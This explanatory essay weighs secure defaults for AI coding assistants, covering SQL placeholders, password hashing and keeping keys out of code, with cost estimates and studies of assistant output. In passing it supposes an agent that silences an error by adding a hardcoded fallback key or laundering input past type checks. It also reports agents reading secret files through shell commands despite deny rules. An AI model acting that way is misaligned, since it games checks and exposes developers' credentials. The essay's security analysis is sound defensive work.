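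The bug is worse in code that saves text, because a comment containing "don't" will fail the same way. Python Discord's *SQL & f-strings*, a help page from a programming community, calls this way of building queries "an endless source of bugs and syntax errors" before it mentions security. A developer could fix the quick version by doubling every quote in the search term, but that takes more work than a placeholder and is easy to forget in the next query.

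### Why this is close to strict dominance

The secure version is strictly dominant only if c0, its extra cost in a prototype, is negative. The minute it takes to read the unfamiliar line costs $2, as before. Suppose that tracing and fixing an apostrophe error takes ten minutes, at a cost of $20. If s is the share of prototypes in which the developer would otherwise run into that error, then

```
c0 = 2 − 20s
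```

The secure version therefore saves time on average if s is more than 10%, even if no prototype ever goes live. Nobody has measured s. It could be close to zero for a member search that the developer tries with three invented names, but is probably far above 10% for an application where people write sentences. A developer who never reads the code doesn't spend the minute, so any avoided error saves them time.

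GitHub's documentation for CodeQL, its code analysis tool, recommends parameters whether or not a value comes from a user, because they remove any need to worry about quoting. That reason also applies to a script that only its author will run. Parameterized queries are the closest of the three examples to strict dominance because they prevent a bug that the developer would meet in a prototype, while password hashing and keeping keys out of source code do not. They fall short of it when the developer wants a vulnerable page for a security class or, rarely, when the database plans a query less efficiently without the actual value.

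OpenSSF (2025) includes parameterized queries in its sample instructions for AI coding assistants. This instruction would be unnecessary if assistants always used them unprompted. OpenSSF also warns that irrelevant instructions can lead an assistant to add needless or even incorrect code. An instruction to parameterize database queries carries little of that risk because it applies only when the assistant writes a query.

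### Where placeholders don't work

A placeholder can replace only a literal, according to the SQLite specification. A literal is a value that appears directly in the command, such as 'ann' or 42. Table names, column names and keywords are not literals, and SQLite needs them to compile the command.

Most queries never run into this limit. In *How to Write Injection-Proof SQL*, Schneier quotes a white paper on Oracle's PL/SQL language, according to which programs rarely need to create SQL while they run. In *PEP 675*, a proposal to extend Python, Srinivasan and Bleaney (2021) examined a sample of open-source projects that use Python's SQLite library. About 67% of calls passed the command as fixed text, and about 33% passed a variable. The 33% figure overstates the problem, because many developers store a fixed query in a variable before they run it.

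Sorting is a common exception. Suppose the club wants visitors to sort members by name or by the date they joined. If the program uses `ORDER BY ?` and binds the word "name", SQLite sorts by the text "name" rather than by the column. That text is the same for every row, so the list stays unsorted and no error appears. A developer or an assistant who notices might go back to pasting in the visitor's text. The safe alternative is a fixed list of allowed names:

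```python
columns = {"name": "name", "joined": "joined_on"}
column = columns.get(request.args.get("sort"), "name")
direction = "DESC" if request.args.get("order") == "desc" else "ASC"
db.execute(f"SELECT name FROM members ORDER BY {column} {direction}")
```

The visitor's choice selects a column name from the source code but never enters the SQL command. The sort direction works the same way, since the program writes either DESC or ASC. This takes three extra lines and perhaps two or three minutes of the developer's time, plus another entry for each new sortable column.

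The same remedy works for table names, although OWASP regards a program that lets users choose tables as poorly designed. Paragon Initiative Enterprises, a security consultancy, suggests rejecting any name that contains characters other than letters, digits and underscores. This avoids maintaining a list, but a visitor could still name any existing column. If the club's site relied on this check, someone could sort members by password and learn something about the passwords from the order.

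Lists of varying length need slightly different code. If an organizer ticks several members to email, `WHERE id IN (?)` has room for only one of them. The program has to create one placeholder per value:

```python
marks = ", ".join("?" * len(ids))
db.execute(f"SELECT email FROM members WHERE id IN ({marks})", ids)
```

For three members, `marks` is `?, ?, ?`, and the database binds each number separately. The extra line takes about a minute to understand. The developer may also have to handle empty lists, which many databases reject, and very long ones, because databases limit the number of placeholders.

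Many applications use an object-relational mapper, a library that presents database rows as ordinary objects and writes most of the SQL. Such libraries normally use placeholders, but they also accept fragments of SQL for queries they can't express. SonarSource says the fragment passed to go-pg's `Where` function should always be constant text, with the values as separate arguments. Following this rule takes no more effort than writing the secure member search.

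A call can look safe and still allow injection. *IDS00-J. Prevent SQL injection*, a Java coding rule from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, says that `PreparedStatement` prevents injection only "when used correctly", and includes an example of incorrect use. If a program pastes a visitor's text into the SQL string before preparing the statement, the database compiles that text as part of the command.

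Parameterized queries can take much more work when users build their own reports. Suppose the club's treasurer wants to choose columns, filters and groupings from a form. The program can assemble the query from fixed lists of names and bind the values, but someone has to write and test a list for every kind of choice, which could easily take a few hours.

If the treasurer wants to type SQL directly, placeholders can't help, because the feature runs the user's commands. The developer then has to limit what those commands can reach. OWASP suggests giving the database account access only to a view, which is a saved query that exposes selected columns. SQLite has no user accounts, so the club would need a different database or a separate read-only copy of the permitted data. Both are application-level controls, and the assistant would again need to estimate the chance of deployment.

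### Making the unsafe query impossible to write

A placeholder in the member search does not protect the next query that someone adds. Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, traces the recurring mistakes to the design of the database function, which accepts any string. A string carries no record of where its parts came from, so the function has no way to separate the developer's text from the visitor's in the combined search command.

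At Google, where Kern is a security engineer, the database function accepts only a type called `TrustedSqlString`. A program can build a value of this type only from text in its own source code, so visitors' input has to go through a placeholder. A developer who tries to put a visitor's search term directly into the query gets an error when compiling the program, before anyone can run it.

Kern reports that the hundreds of Google applications using these functions have had no reported SQL injection vulnerability for more than a decade. This is Google's own count and can't include flaws that nobody found, but it's still strong evidence for the approach because SQL injection is so common elsewhere.

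The wrapper around the database function takes only a few lines, but it doesn't help if developers can bypass it. A codebase also needs an automatic check that blocks the ordinary function, experts who approve exceptions, and safe tools that cover nearly everything developers want to do. Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) describes an exception for analytics applications that run their users' own SQL. Developers of these applications can use the `unsafequery` package if a security engineer approves. One engineer at a time reviews these requests part-time for hundreds to thousands of developers.

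Existing code has to be changed gradually. Google first marks every old use of the unsafe function as exempt, then blocks new uses and replaces the old ones one by one. Its engineers can do this because most of the company's code is in a single repository that they can search and modify.

Srinivasan and Bleaney brought the idea to Python with `LiteralString`, a type for text that comes entirely from source code. It allows the sorting example above once the developer labels the column names with this type, but it rejects a query that contains a visitor's search term. The protection works only if the developer runs a type checker, a separate tool that examines code before it runs, because Python treats the query as ordinary text. The Python Steering Council approved the proposal in *Accepting PEP 675* but expected it would be hard to restrict widely used functions that already accept any string.

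Other tools need less preparation, but their reliability varies. According to OpenSSF, Bandit, a Python scanner, flags a query that code assembles from strings on one line but misses the same query assembled over two. Google's *SafeSql*, a Java library, lets developers write `LIKE '%{name}%'` and binds the name for them. The secure version then looks almost exactly like the quick one, so developers don't need even the minute of reading.

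These types can't stop someone determined to get around them. Kern describes how a program could "launder" a visitor's text by rebuilding it one character at a time from a table of trusted letters. He considers this unlikely at Google because well-intentioned developers would recognize it as inappropriate. It's less clear that this holds for an agent told to make an error go away, especially if the developer doesn't read the code.

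Kern argues that the approach is cheap because hundreds of applications share its cost, but the running club has only one application. If a wrapper and a type checker take half an hour to set up, they cost $60. If they prevent a further $250 in expected losses from queries added later, their threshold is 24%, compared with 0.08% for the one-minute control.

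## Hashed passwords

A parameterized query in the member search stops visitors from reading the password column through the search box. The database file can still leak, for example if the developer loses a laptop, leaves a backup in a public folder, or uploads the file to GitHub with the code. Hashing the passwords doesn't prevent these leaks, but it limits what a stranger can do with the file.

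### What the site stores and checks

The secure version of the members' site calls one library function at sign-up and another at login. Both come from Werkzeug, a library that Flask installs automatically:

```python
from werkzeug.security import generate_password_hash, check_password_hash

# at sign-up
stored = generate_password_hash(request.form["password"], method="scrypt:131072:8:1")

# at login
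if check_password_hash(row["password"], request.form["password"]):
```

At sign-up, the function generates a salt, a random value that differs for every member. It feeds the salt and the password into scrypt, a slow one-way function that also needs a lot of memory by design. The numbers after "scrypt" set the work factor, which is the amount of computing that each hash takes. The site then saves a single piece of text:

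```
scrypt:131072:8:1$salt$hash
```

At login, the second function reads the settings and the salt from this text, hashes the typed password the same way, and compares the two hashes. If they match, the member typed the right password, so the site does not need to store the original.

The salt isn't secret. It gives two members with the same password different hashes, so an attacker has to guess each member's password separately and can't look the hashes up in a list prepared in advance.

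The comparison should also take the same time however many characters match, because otherwise the response time could reveal how many do. *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, requires this of servers that receive the password itself. Werkzeug's function already does this, so the developer doesn't have to know about the problem.

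### Guessing passwords from a leaked file

An attacker who gets the file from the quick version can simply read the passwords.

Encrypted passwords can be decrypted, and a site that does this at every login has to keep the key accessible. Kaspersky's *Password storage as the cornerstone of security* points out that the key can then easily leak together with the database, which lets the attacker decrypt the passwords.

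MD5 and SHA-256 are hash functions, so they have no key that could leak. An attacker instead guesses likely passwords, hashes each one and compares the result with the stored hashes. Programmers like SHA-256 for checking large files because it is fast, but that speed also helps an attacker guess passwords. Whited therefore rules out both functions for storing passwords, although he accepts that SHA-256 is cryptographically secure.

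There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lowercase letters. If an attacker's machine can try ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, it can test them all in 21 seconds. If a slow hash limits the same machine to 1,000 guesses a second, the search takes more than six years. Because of the salts, the attacker then has to repeat the search for the next member.

A slow hash doesn't protect a member whose password is "password1". Attackers try common passwords first, and at 1,000 guesses a second they can try the 10,000 most common in ten seconds. A slow hash also doesn't stop guesses typed into the login page, so the application has to limit failed attempts.

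### Recommended settings

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, requires sites to salt passwords and hash them with a function that has an adjustable work factor. The salt must be at least 32 bits long, and the site must check the whole password rather than truncating it. The guidelines give no number for the work factor, but say it should be as high as the server can comfortably handle and should rise as computers get faster.

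OWASP does, and Vaadata's *how to update passwords in database to secure their storage with argon2* lists its minimums. OWASP's first choice is Argon2id, a newer function than scrypt, and bcrypt is for older systems. Whited recommends the same order of preference but not always the same settings:

| Function | OWASP | Whited |
|---|---|---|
| Argon2id | 19 MiB of memory, 2 passes | 2 GiB of memory, 2 passes |
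| scrypt | cost 2^17, block size 8 | cost 2^17, block size 8 |
| bcrypt | work factor 10 | work factor 12 |

The 131072 in the code above is 2^17, so it meets both recommendations. If the developer leaves out the `method` argument, Werkzeug uses a lower value. A fourth function, PBKDF2, repeats a fast hash, at least 600,000 times in Whited's draft. Both sources recommend it mainly for systems that must comply with FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptography.

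The two figures for Argon2id differ by a factor of more than 100, and other guides fall in between. 0xn3va's *Password Storage*, for example, sets the minimum at 64 MB. Whited's setting wouldn't run on the cheapest rented servers, which have less than 2 GiB of memory. For the running club, using any of these settings instead of storing passwords in plain text matters far more than which setting is used. An assistant can reasonably use OWASP's minimum and leave the developer to raise it. Raising it later is easy because the settings are stored with each hash, which NIST recommends for this reason.

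NIST also advises an extra step that uses a secret key, stored separately from the hashes. Someone who has only the database then can't test password guesses. This is good protection, but it takes more than two function calls, because the developer has to create the key, store it safely and never lose it.

### Passwords that members use elsewhere

Apart from the passwords, the running club's database contains little that a thief would want, perhaps names, email addresses and some race times. An older copy of OWASP's *Password Storage Cheat Sheet* states as fact that most people reuse passwords between applications, and O'Reilly's *Password Storage* makes the same point about websites. If a club password also opens a member's email account, a thief can use that account to reset the member's passwords on many other sites. The club's developer can't see or undo this loss.

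Hashing limits the damage from a leak but doesn't make one less likely, so rL in the cost comparison is the expected loss that hashing avoids. Suppose 5% of live sites like this one leak their database, a leak causes the same $50,000 loss as before, and hashing would avoid $20,000 of it. Then rL is $1,000. If the developer needs two minutes to read the new lines, at a cost of $4, the threshold probability is 0.4%. With a tenth of that rL, the threshold would be 4%, which is still low, but the parameterized query leaves more room for error in the estimates.

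Storing unhashed passwords can do harm even in a prototype, although the comparison has so far assumed that the quick version is harmless at that stage. A developer may ask a few friends to test sign-up, and a friend may well type a password they already use elsewhere. If that password leaks, it could expose the friend's real email account.

If five friends do this, the file has a 2% chance of leaking, and each exposed password costs $50 on average, then the quick version has an expected loss of $5, compared with $4 for reading the secure version. This makes c0 negative, so hashing is the better choice even for a site that never goes live. These figures are invented, and the benefit goes to the friends rather than the developer. There is no such benefit if the site has only made-up accounts on a laptop.

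### Programmers who take the login page for an exercise

Human programmers have also long faced uncertainty about deployment. When someone asks for a login page as coursework, a skill test or a prototype, the programmer has to decide how seriously to take it. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues studied programmers in *Why do developers get password storage wrong?*, a qualitative usability study from 2017. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) cite it in *Security Is More Than a Library Call* as part of the evidence that developers repeatedly struggle to store passwords correctly. They also cite research showing that the sources developers consult can substantially change how secure their code is.

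Programmers can store passwords insecurely for two different reasons. Some don't know how to hash a password, or pick MD5 from an old tutorial. Others know how but assume that nobody will ever use the page. Teaching helps the first group but does little for the second, who have guessed that the code won't be deployed. An AI assistant makes the same guess when it takes "quick" to mean "throwaway". A secure default works in both cases because it doesn't require the programmer to know how to hash passwords or anyone to guess whether the code will be deployed.

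Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, asked five assistant set-ups to build a small Flask and SQLite application with sign-up and login, a task very close to the members' site. The basic prompt didn't mention security, but four of the five set-ups still used a strong password hash, three of them through Werkzeug. The fifth, GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, used a fast SHA hash, and changed to PBKDF2 when the prompt asked for a "secure" system.

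So assistants already seem to hash passwords almost by habit, and newer models have since replaced all the ones in this test. But every prompt for the application included an instruction to make it "production-ready", so the experiment can't show what assistants do when a developer gives no hint about deployment or says that the site is just for practice. There is also only one result for each assistant and prompt, which is too few to tell a habit from chance.

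### What a later repair can fix

A developer can often fix bad password storage without involving the site's members. If the passwords are stored in plain text, a short script can read them, hash them all at once and overwrite the originals. This is the only way in which plain text is easier to deal with than MD5.

A site that stores only MD5 hashes doesn't have the passwords, so it can't feed them into a better function until each member next logs in. When the member types the password, the site can check it against the old hash, compute a new one and store that instead. *Migrating Password Hashing Algorithms In Lucee CFML 5.3.7.47* works through this for a change from MD5 to bcrypt and finds it not very complicated. Some frameworks have the method built in. CakePHP's password hashers, for example, can try several functions in turn, so old and new hashes work side by side.

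Members who never come back keep their MD5 hashes, which is a serious gap on a site that people try once and forget. The developer can close it by wrapping the old hashes, which means immediately running each one through a slow function. At login, the site then computes MD5 first and the slow function second. *Migrating weaker password hashes by nesting them in an outer hash* describes this approach and notes that login products usually accept the standard functions, but a home-made combination may need a custom adapter or may not work at all.

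Wrapping can also create a vulnerability that is easy to miss. After the change, some accounts hold a slow hash of an MD5 hash and newer ones hold a slow hash of the password itself, and the two look alike. A reader's comment on *Migrating to password_verify*, a blog post about PHP, explains that if the site tries both methods on every account, an attacker with an old copy of the database can log in by typing a member's MD5 hash into the password box. The site runs that hash through the slow function and gets a match, so the attacker never has to guess the password. To prevent this, the site has to record which method it used for each account.

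None of these repairs protects a copy of the database that has already left the site. If someone downloaded the file in March, they can still read the passwords in it after the club hashes its own copy in April. The club can force its members to choose new passwords for the site, but it can only ask them to change the ones they reused elsewhere. The passwords also stay readable in the developer's old backups, and in a database file that was uploaded to GitHub with an early version of the code and is still in the project's history.

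The outcome therefore depends on whether the repair comes before the leak. Snyk, which sells security tools, argues that the repair often comes late, because developers write login code early in a project and later avoid changing it for fear of breaking everything that relies on it. Snyk presents this as an observation and gives no measurements.

### What hashing costs the developer

For the members' site, hashing adds an import and changes two lines. This is a slightly bigger change than a line-level control because sign-up and login have to change together. If only one changes, nobody can log in, and the developer will notice at the first attempt.

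Research by Hermann and colleagues suggests that counting only function calls misses much of the code that security requires. They went through nine large Java systems by hand and marked 183,395 of about 2.1 million lines as security code. The typical location was a single line, but the systems also contained a lot of custom code connecting security libraries to the rest of the system. These were mature projects, such as the server behind the Signal messenger, chosen partly for their size, so the proportions are a poor guide to a three-page site. Counting only function calls would still be misleading for one feature that the club will probably want.

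A developer can look up a forgotten password stored in plain text but not a hashed one, so a site that hashes passwords needs a way to set new ones. A proper reset page, which emails links that expire, is application-level work and could take hours. While the site is a prototype, the developer can write a few lines of code to overwrite a test account's hash, or just sign up again.

For a quick Flask site with no stated purpose, Werkzeug is probably the better default for hashing passwords because Flask already installs it. OWASP prefers Argon2id, which needs a separate package such as argon2-cffi that has to be monitored for security advisories in production. The two calls in argon2-cffi are as short as Werkzeug's, but a wrong password raises an error instead of returning `False`, as the Python example in PentesterLab's *Security Glossary* shows, so the login code has to catch it.

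Bcrypt, which is still common in tutorials, accepts only 72 bytes of a password, or as few as 50 in some versions. The other functions have no such limit in practice. Most people's passwords fit, but a long passphrase may not, particularly in alphabets where each letter takes two or three bytes. A version that silently ignores the extra bytes breaks NIST's rule about checking the whole password. RFC Editor's *Argon2 Memory-Hard Function for Password Hashing and Proof-of-Work Applications* sets Argon2's limit at about four billion bytes.

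Some developers get round the limit by hashing the password with SHA-256 and then hashing the result with bcrypt. A question on Stack Exchange quotes OWASP's advice against this, partly because of "password shucking". If another site has leaked plain SHA-256 hashes of its members' passwords, an attacker can run those hashes through bcrypt and check whether any match the club's. A match means that both sites hold the same password, which the attacker can then guess at SHA-256 speed. MD5 hashes wrapped in bcrypt have the same weakness, so they are worth replacing with a direct hash of the password when the member next logs in.

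The database column also has to be long enough for the hash. The code above stores a 163-character string, whereas a bcrypt hash has 60 characters. SQLite doesn't enforce column lengths, so the club's site is unaffected, but a stricter database would reject the string or truncate it to fit a 100-character column. If the assistant writes the table definition itself, it can avoid this without extra work. If the table already exists, it has to check the column's length.

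Hashing slows automated tests, because every test that creates a member and logs in computes two hashes. Stella Ops' *Authority Password Hashing Guidance* puts one Argon2id hash at OWASP's minimum at about 175 milliseconds on a machine with four virtual processors, so 200 such tests would take an extra 70 seconds per run. A prototype rarely has that many tests, and a developer whose prototype does can use a lower work factor for testing, as Stella Ops allows, provided that the live site doesn't use the same setting. Hashing also adds some load to a live site's server when many members log in at once.

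## Secrets kept out of source code

The site signs its login cookies with the key "dev", which appears on the *Application Setup* page of Flask's official tutorial. A visitor who tries that key can forge a cookie and log in without a password, even though the members' passwords are hashed. A long random key would be too hard to guess, but if it is kept in the source code, anyone who gets a copy of the code also gets the key.

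### How a key escapes

Most developers keep their code in Git, which stores a snapshot of the project each time they commit a change. Suppose the club's developer commits a file that contains the key, then deletes the line the next day. The new snapshot doesn't contain the key, but the old one stays in the project's history. A friend who copies the project normally receives the whole history. If the developer makes the repository public, strangers can read the history too.

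Automated searches can find a key almost immediately after it is uploaded to a public GitHub repository. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, uploaded a known piece of text to GitHub once a minute for a day. It appeared in search results after a median of 20 seconds. They also monitored real leaked keys and found 81% still in place after 16 days. Some developers had deleted the key but kept the repository. None of them had rewritten the repository's Git history, so anyone could still read the key there.

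Rewriting the repository's history doesn't remove the key from copies other people already have, so the developer has to replace it. This is easy for a signing key, because a new one makes every forged cookie invalid and members only have to log in again. Flask's *Configuration Handling* describes a list of old keys that the site can keep accepting so that members stay logged in. A leaked key should never go on that list, since forged cookies would keep working. If the key belongs to an outside service, such as an email provider, the developer has to cancel it there and update every program that uses it.

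### How many keys leak, and how long they work

Meli and colleagues searched nearly six months of new GitHub files and a snapshot of 13% of open-source repositories. They found 201,642 different keys and estimated from a manual review of 240 that 89% were sensitive. They looked only for private key files and for keys from 11 platforms with recognizable formats, so the real number was higher. Their search would not have found Flask signing keys, which have no recognizable format.

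The newest large count is GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of commits grew by 43%, so leaks per commit fell slightly. GitGuardian sells tools that detect secrets, and its count comes from its own scans. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that a vendor's count like this depends on what the detectors recognize and how they treat duplicates, so it isn't a census. A detected key may also never have worked. Of 24,008 secrets that GitGuardian found in configuration files for connecting AI models to outside tools, it could confirm that 2,117 (8.8%) worked.

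GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The monthly rate for Claude Code peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by humans alone. The average for the year is higher than the worst month, so the two sets of figures are inconsistent. Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long for much of the year, so the gap per line of code was smaller. The co-author label doesn't show whether the assistant or the developer added the secret.

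GitGuardian retested keys that it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% were still valid in January 2026. It says a key is hard to replace once people have copied it into several repositories, build systems and container images (packaged copies of an application), because the change might break something.

### Reading the key from the environment

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives from the system when it starts. The secure version of the members' site reads its key from one:

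```python
import os

app.secret_key = os.environ.get("SECRET_KEY")
if not app.secret_key:
    raise RuntimeError("SECRET_KEY is not set. See .env.example for instructions.")
```

On the developer's laptop, the value comes from a file called `.env`. Flask's command-line tool loads this file automatically if the developer has installed python-dotenv, a small package. The project then has three extra files:

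```
# .env (stays on this computer)
SECRET_KEY=the long random key goes here

# .env.example (part of the project)
# Copy this file to .env and paste in the output of:
# python -c "import secrets; print(secrets.token_hex())"
SECRET_KEY=

# .gitignore (tells Git to leave .env out)
.env
```

The sample file shows a new helper which values the program needs without revealing them. It leaves each value empty because people who copy a placeholder such as "change-me" may never change it, whereas an empty value triggers the error message.

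### What the extra setup costs

Keeping secrets out of source code takes more work than using a parameterized query or hashing a password. Someone has to create the file, generate a key and install the package, and a friend who copies the project has to do the same before the site will start. This default is a small application-level control because it adds configuration outside the code.

Suppose the setup takes five minutes, or $10 of the developer's time, and another five minutes on the live server if the code is deployed. If keeping the key secret lowers the expected loss of a live site by $500, the setup is worthwhile when the probability of deployment is above about 2%. A developer who has never heard of environment variables might need half an hour on the laptop, which raises the threshold to 12%, and a weekend experiment might not meet that.

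An agent that can run commands can do most of this work itself by generating the key, writing all three files and installing the package, so the site starts on the first try. If the developer then needs only a minute to read what the agent did, the threshold is about 0.4%. An assistant that only suggests code can't do this, so it should at least give the exact commands.

Keys for outside services can cause losses even if the site never goes live. A key for a paid AI service works from the day the developer gets it, whereas a signing key is worthless to a thief without a site to log in to. The risk then depends on whether the developer publishes the code, for example to show a friend. If this has a 5% chance of leading to a $400 bill, the expected loss from hardcoding the key is $20, twice the cost of the five-minute setup. The secure version is then cheaper even for a prototype, and the developer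 gets the savings. GitGuardian notes that developers too often use real credentials in prototypes and that some of these end up in public.

### When the variable is missing

If nobody has set the variable, the program can stop with a message, generate a random key, or use a fixed string from the source code.

| Design | On the laptop | On the live site |
|---|---|---|
| Stop with a message | The site won't start until there is a key | The site won't start until there is a key |
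| Generate a random key | The site works, but each restart logs everyone out | The site works, but each restart logs everyone out |
| Use a fixed string | The site works | The site works, and anyone who knows the string can log in as any member |

Stopping with a message works particularly well because the assistant doesn't have to predict whether the code will be deployed. Git doesn't copy `.env` to the server with the rest of the code, so the developer sees the message the first time the site starts there.

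The program needs its own check for a secret key because Flask will start without one. According to *Handling missing secret keys*, a guide to Flask's sessions, a program without a key can read a session but gets an error when it first tries to change one. On the members' site, the home page would load normally, but the first login would fail.

Generating a random key each time the program starts is equally secure and needs no setup, but Flask's development server restarts whenever the code changes, so the developer would have to log in again after every edit. A live site running several processes could give each one a different key, and members would be logged out seemingly at random. On a laptop, the program can avoid the repeated logins by saving the key to a file that Git ignores, which is a good alternative when the assistant can't create `.env` itself.

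The fixed string takes the least code and looks almost the same as the secure version:

```python
app.secret_key = os.environ.get("SECRET_KEY", "dev")
```

If nobody sets the variable on the server, the site signs its cookies with "dev", as in the quick version, and again nothing looks wrong. A reviewer who sees `os.environ` may also assume that the key is safe. Flask's tutorial likewise sets "dev" first and replaces it only if a separate configuration file exists. The warning that attackers could use "dev" to modify the cookie comes on a later page, *Deploy to Production*.

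Apache Superset, a data-charting tool built on Flask, shows how often people miss such a warning. It came with a default signing key that its documentation told administrators to change. In *CVE-2023-27524*, Sunkavally (2023) requested the login pages of servers on the public internet and tested which key had signed each cookie. In October 2021, 918 of 1,288 servers (71%) used the default.

Superset's maintainers then changed the default to "CHANGE_ME_TO_A_COMPLEX_RANDOM_SECRET" and added a warning to the logs. In February 2023, 2,124 of 3,176 servers (67%) still used one of four published keys. Some of these may have been demonstrations with no real data, but Sunkavally found large companies, government agencies and universities among their operators. NVD's record, *CVE-2023-27524*, links to CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

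Moving a key out of the source code doesn't help if an attacker can guess it. Superset's maintainers made it stop at startup if it finds the default key, but a Docker configuration file supplied another fixed key, "TEST_NON_DEV_SECRET", which the check let through. An assistant can make the same mistake by putting a working key in a sample or deployment file. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) found "supersecretkey" in 1,182 of 20,656 generated applications, as well as predictable secrets in `.env` files.

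A developer who sees the startup error might ask an agent to make it go away, and the agent could do that by adding `"dev"` as a fallback key. The error message should therefore explain how to create a key. A developer who insists on a hardcoded key has made an explicit choice, which is a different problem from an insecure default.

### What environment variables don't protect

An environment variable keeps a value out of the source code, but it doesn't encrypt the value or control which parts of the program can read it. Any code that sends the value elsewhere can still leak it.

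The most public leak happens when a build tool copies a secret's value into JavaScript for the browser. The source code contains only the variable's name, but the finished file contains the key and is sent to every visitor. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services. Of the exposures in JavaScript, 62% appeared only in these finished files, so a scan of the source code would miss them. Misconfigured environment variables were among the causes. The credentials had been public for an average of 12 months, and about half disappeared within two weeks after the researchers notified the owners.

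The club's site builds its pages on the server, so it doesn't have this problem yet. If the developer adds a feature that calls a paid service from the browser, storing the key in `.env` won't keep it secret, so the request has to go through the server. Keys designed to be public, like Moltbook's Supabase key, are an exception.

Logs and error pages can also reveal secrets. In debug mode, Flask responds to an unexpected error with an interactive debugger, and someone who gains access to it on a live site can read the program's variables. Flask's documentation warns against using this mode in production. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of AI applications on public hosting platforms, found 138 applications that recorded credentials such as OpenAI keys in their logs.

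A program also normally passes its environment variables to any other program it starts. If the club's site runs a separate tool to resize photos, that tool receives the signing key, which it doesn't need. Malicious packages exploit this kind of access. GitGuardian analyzed data that one such attack collected from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. On average, each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine.

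The `.env` file can end up in the repository despite `.gitignore`, because Git keeps tracking a file that someone committed before adding the rule. Docker doesn't follow `.gitignore`, so a container image that includes the whole project folder will contain `.env` unless the developer excludes it separately. Some developers misunderstand `.gitignore` and put secrets in the file itself, which should contain only the names of files to leave out. Meli and colleagues found 58 such secrets in three weeks.

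An automatic scan before each commit can catch some secrets left in source code. GitHub (2026) now lets coding agents run one in repositories that have its Secret Protection product. Such scans work best for keys with a recognizable format, so they could miss a random signing key.

### Coding agents that read the project folder

A coding agent may read a `.env` file that Git ignores. Defra's *Security*, guidance from the UK's environment department, warns that assistants index the whole project folder and can read the secrets in it. With a hosted model, whatever the agent reads goes to the company that runs the model. The agent may also copy a key into code, a command or a saved log.

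Defra recommends an ignore file that tells the assistant which files to skip. This is worth the minute it takes, but it doesn't reliably keep the assistant from reading those files. Freitag, in *Claude Code permissions*, points out that a rule against reading `.env` blocks the agent's file-reading tools, but an ordinary system command can still print the file. Moving `.env` out of the project folder helps only in some modes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's file tools ask before reading outside the folder in manual mode but not in auto mode.

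An agent can also see a key without opening the file that holds it. If the agent runs the site to investigate an error and the program prints its settings, the key enters the text that the model reads. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) says existing secret detectors don't cover this route. Telling the agent to leave secrets alone relies on the agent's judgment. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 studies and found that most proposed defenses also rely on the agent's judgment.

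The easiest protection is to use different keys on the laptop and the live server. An agent that reads the laptop's `.env` then gets a signing key that protects only made-up accounts. For paid services, the developer can often create a separate test key with a low spending limit. Stronger protection takes more effort. eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes a password manager that provides a virtual `.env` file and asks the developer to approve each attempt to read it.

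### When a secrets manager is worth it

A secrets manager is a service that stores credentials in one place, controls which people and programs can read each one, and records who reads it. Many can also replace keys automatically. GitGuardian recommends storing credentials centrally and replacing them regularly, then switching to ones that expire quickly, so that a leaked credential soon becomes useless.

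To use a secrets manager, the developer has to set up the service, decide who can access what, change the program to fetch its keys, and plan for outages. The program also needs a way to prove its identity to the service, which can mean another secret to protect. If this takes four hours, it costs $480. The running club has one server and one signing key, so a secrets manager might prevent only another $100 in expected losses. It would then cost more than it saves even if the site were certain to go live.

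A company with several servers, a changing staff and customers' payment records needs to know who can read each key and to replace keys when someone leaves. If a secrets manager prevents $5,000 in losses for such a company, the threshold is about 10%, and the assistant should ask about the company's plans before building anything. The staff also have to use the secrets manager consistently. In GitGuardian's data, 28% of incidents began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people often paste keys to fix an urgent problem.

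## What assistants write when nobody mentions security

If assistants already use query placeholders, hash passwords and keep keys out of source code without being asked, the argument for low-effort secure defaults describes what they already do. This now seems largely true for the club's search query and stored passwords, but tests from 2026 found much bigger gaps in other controls. The tests' overall scores also differ widely.

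### Twenty-four programs from three Claude models

Vanta sells software that helps companies pass security audits. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), its researchers gave four programming tasks to three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The tasks were to write a tool that uploads files to Amazon's S3 storage service, a login service in Python, a configuration for an Amazon-hosted database, and a page where people upload documents along with their name and email address.

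Each model did each task twice, in separate sessions. The first prompt didn't mention security. The second was the same prompt plus one sentence saying that the data was sensitive and that the program was subject to SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that handle customers' data. Before generating any code, the researchers wrote a checklist of 12 to 15 items for each task, such as a strong password hash and encrypted storage. In the table, the first figure is the share of items that a program satisfied with the plain prompt, and the second is the share with the SOC 2 sentence.

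| Task | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login service | 86% → 86% | 79% → 86% | 86% → 89% |
| Database configuration | 77% → 100% | 77% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Document upload | 50% → 92% | 50% → 100% | 75% → 100% |
| S3 upload tool | 47% → 87% | 47% → 93% | 50% → 100% |

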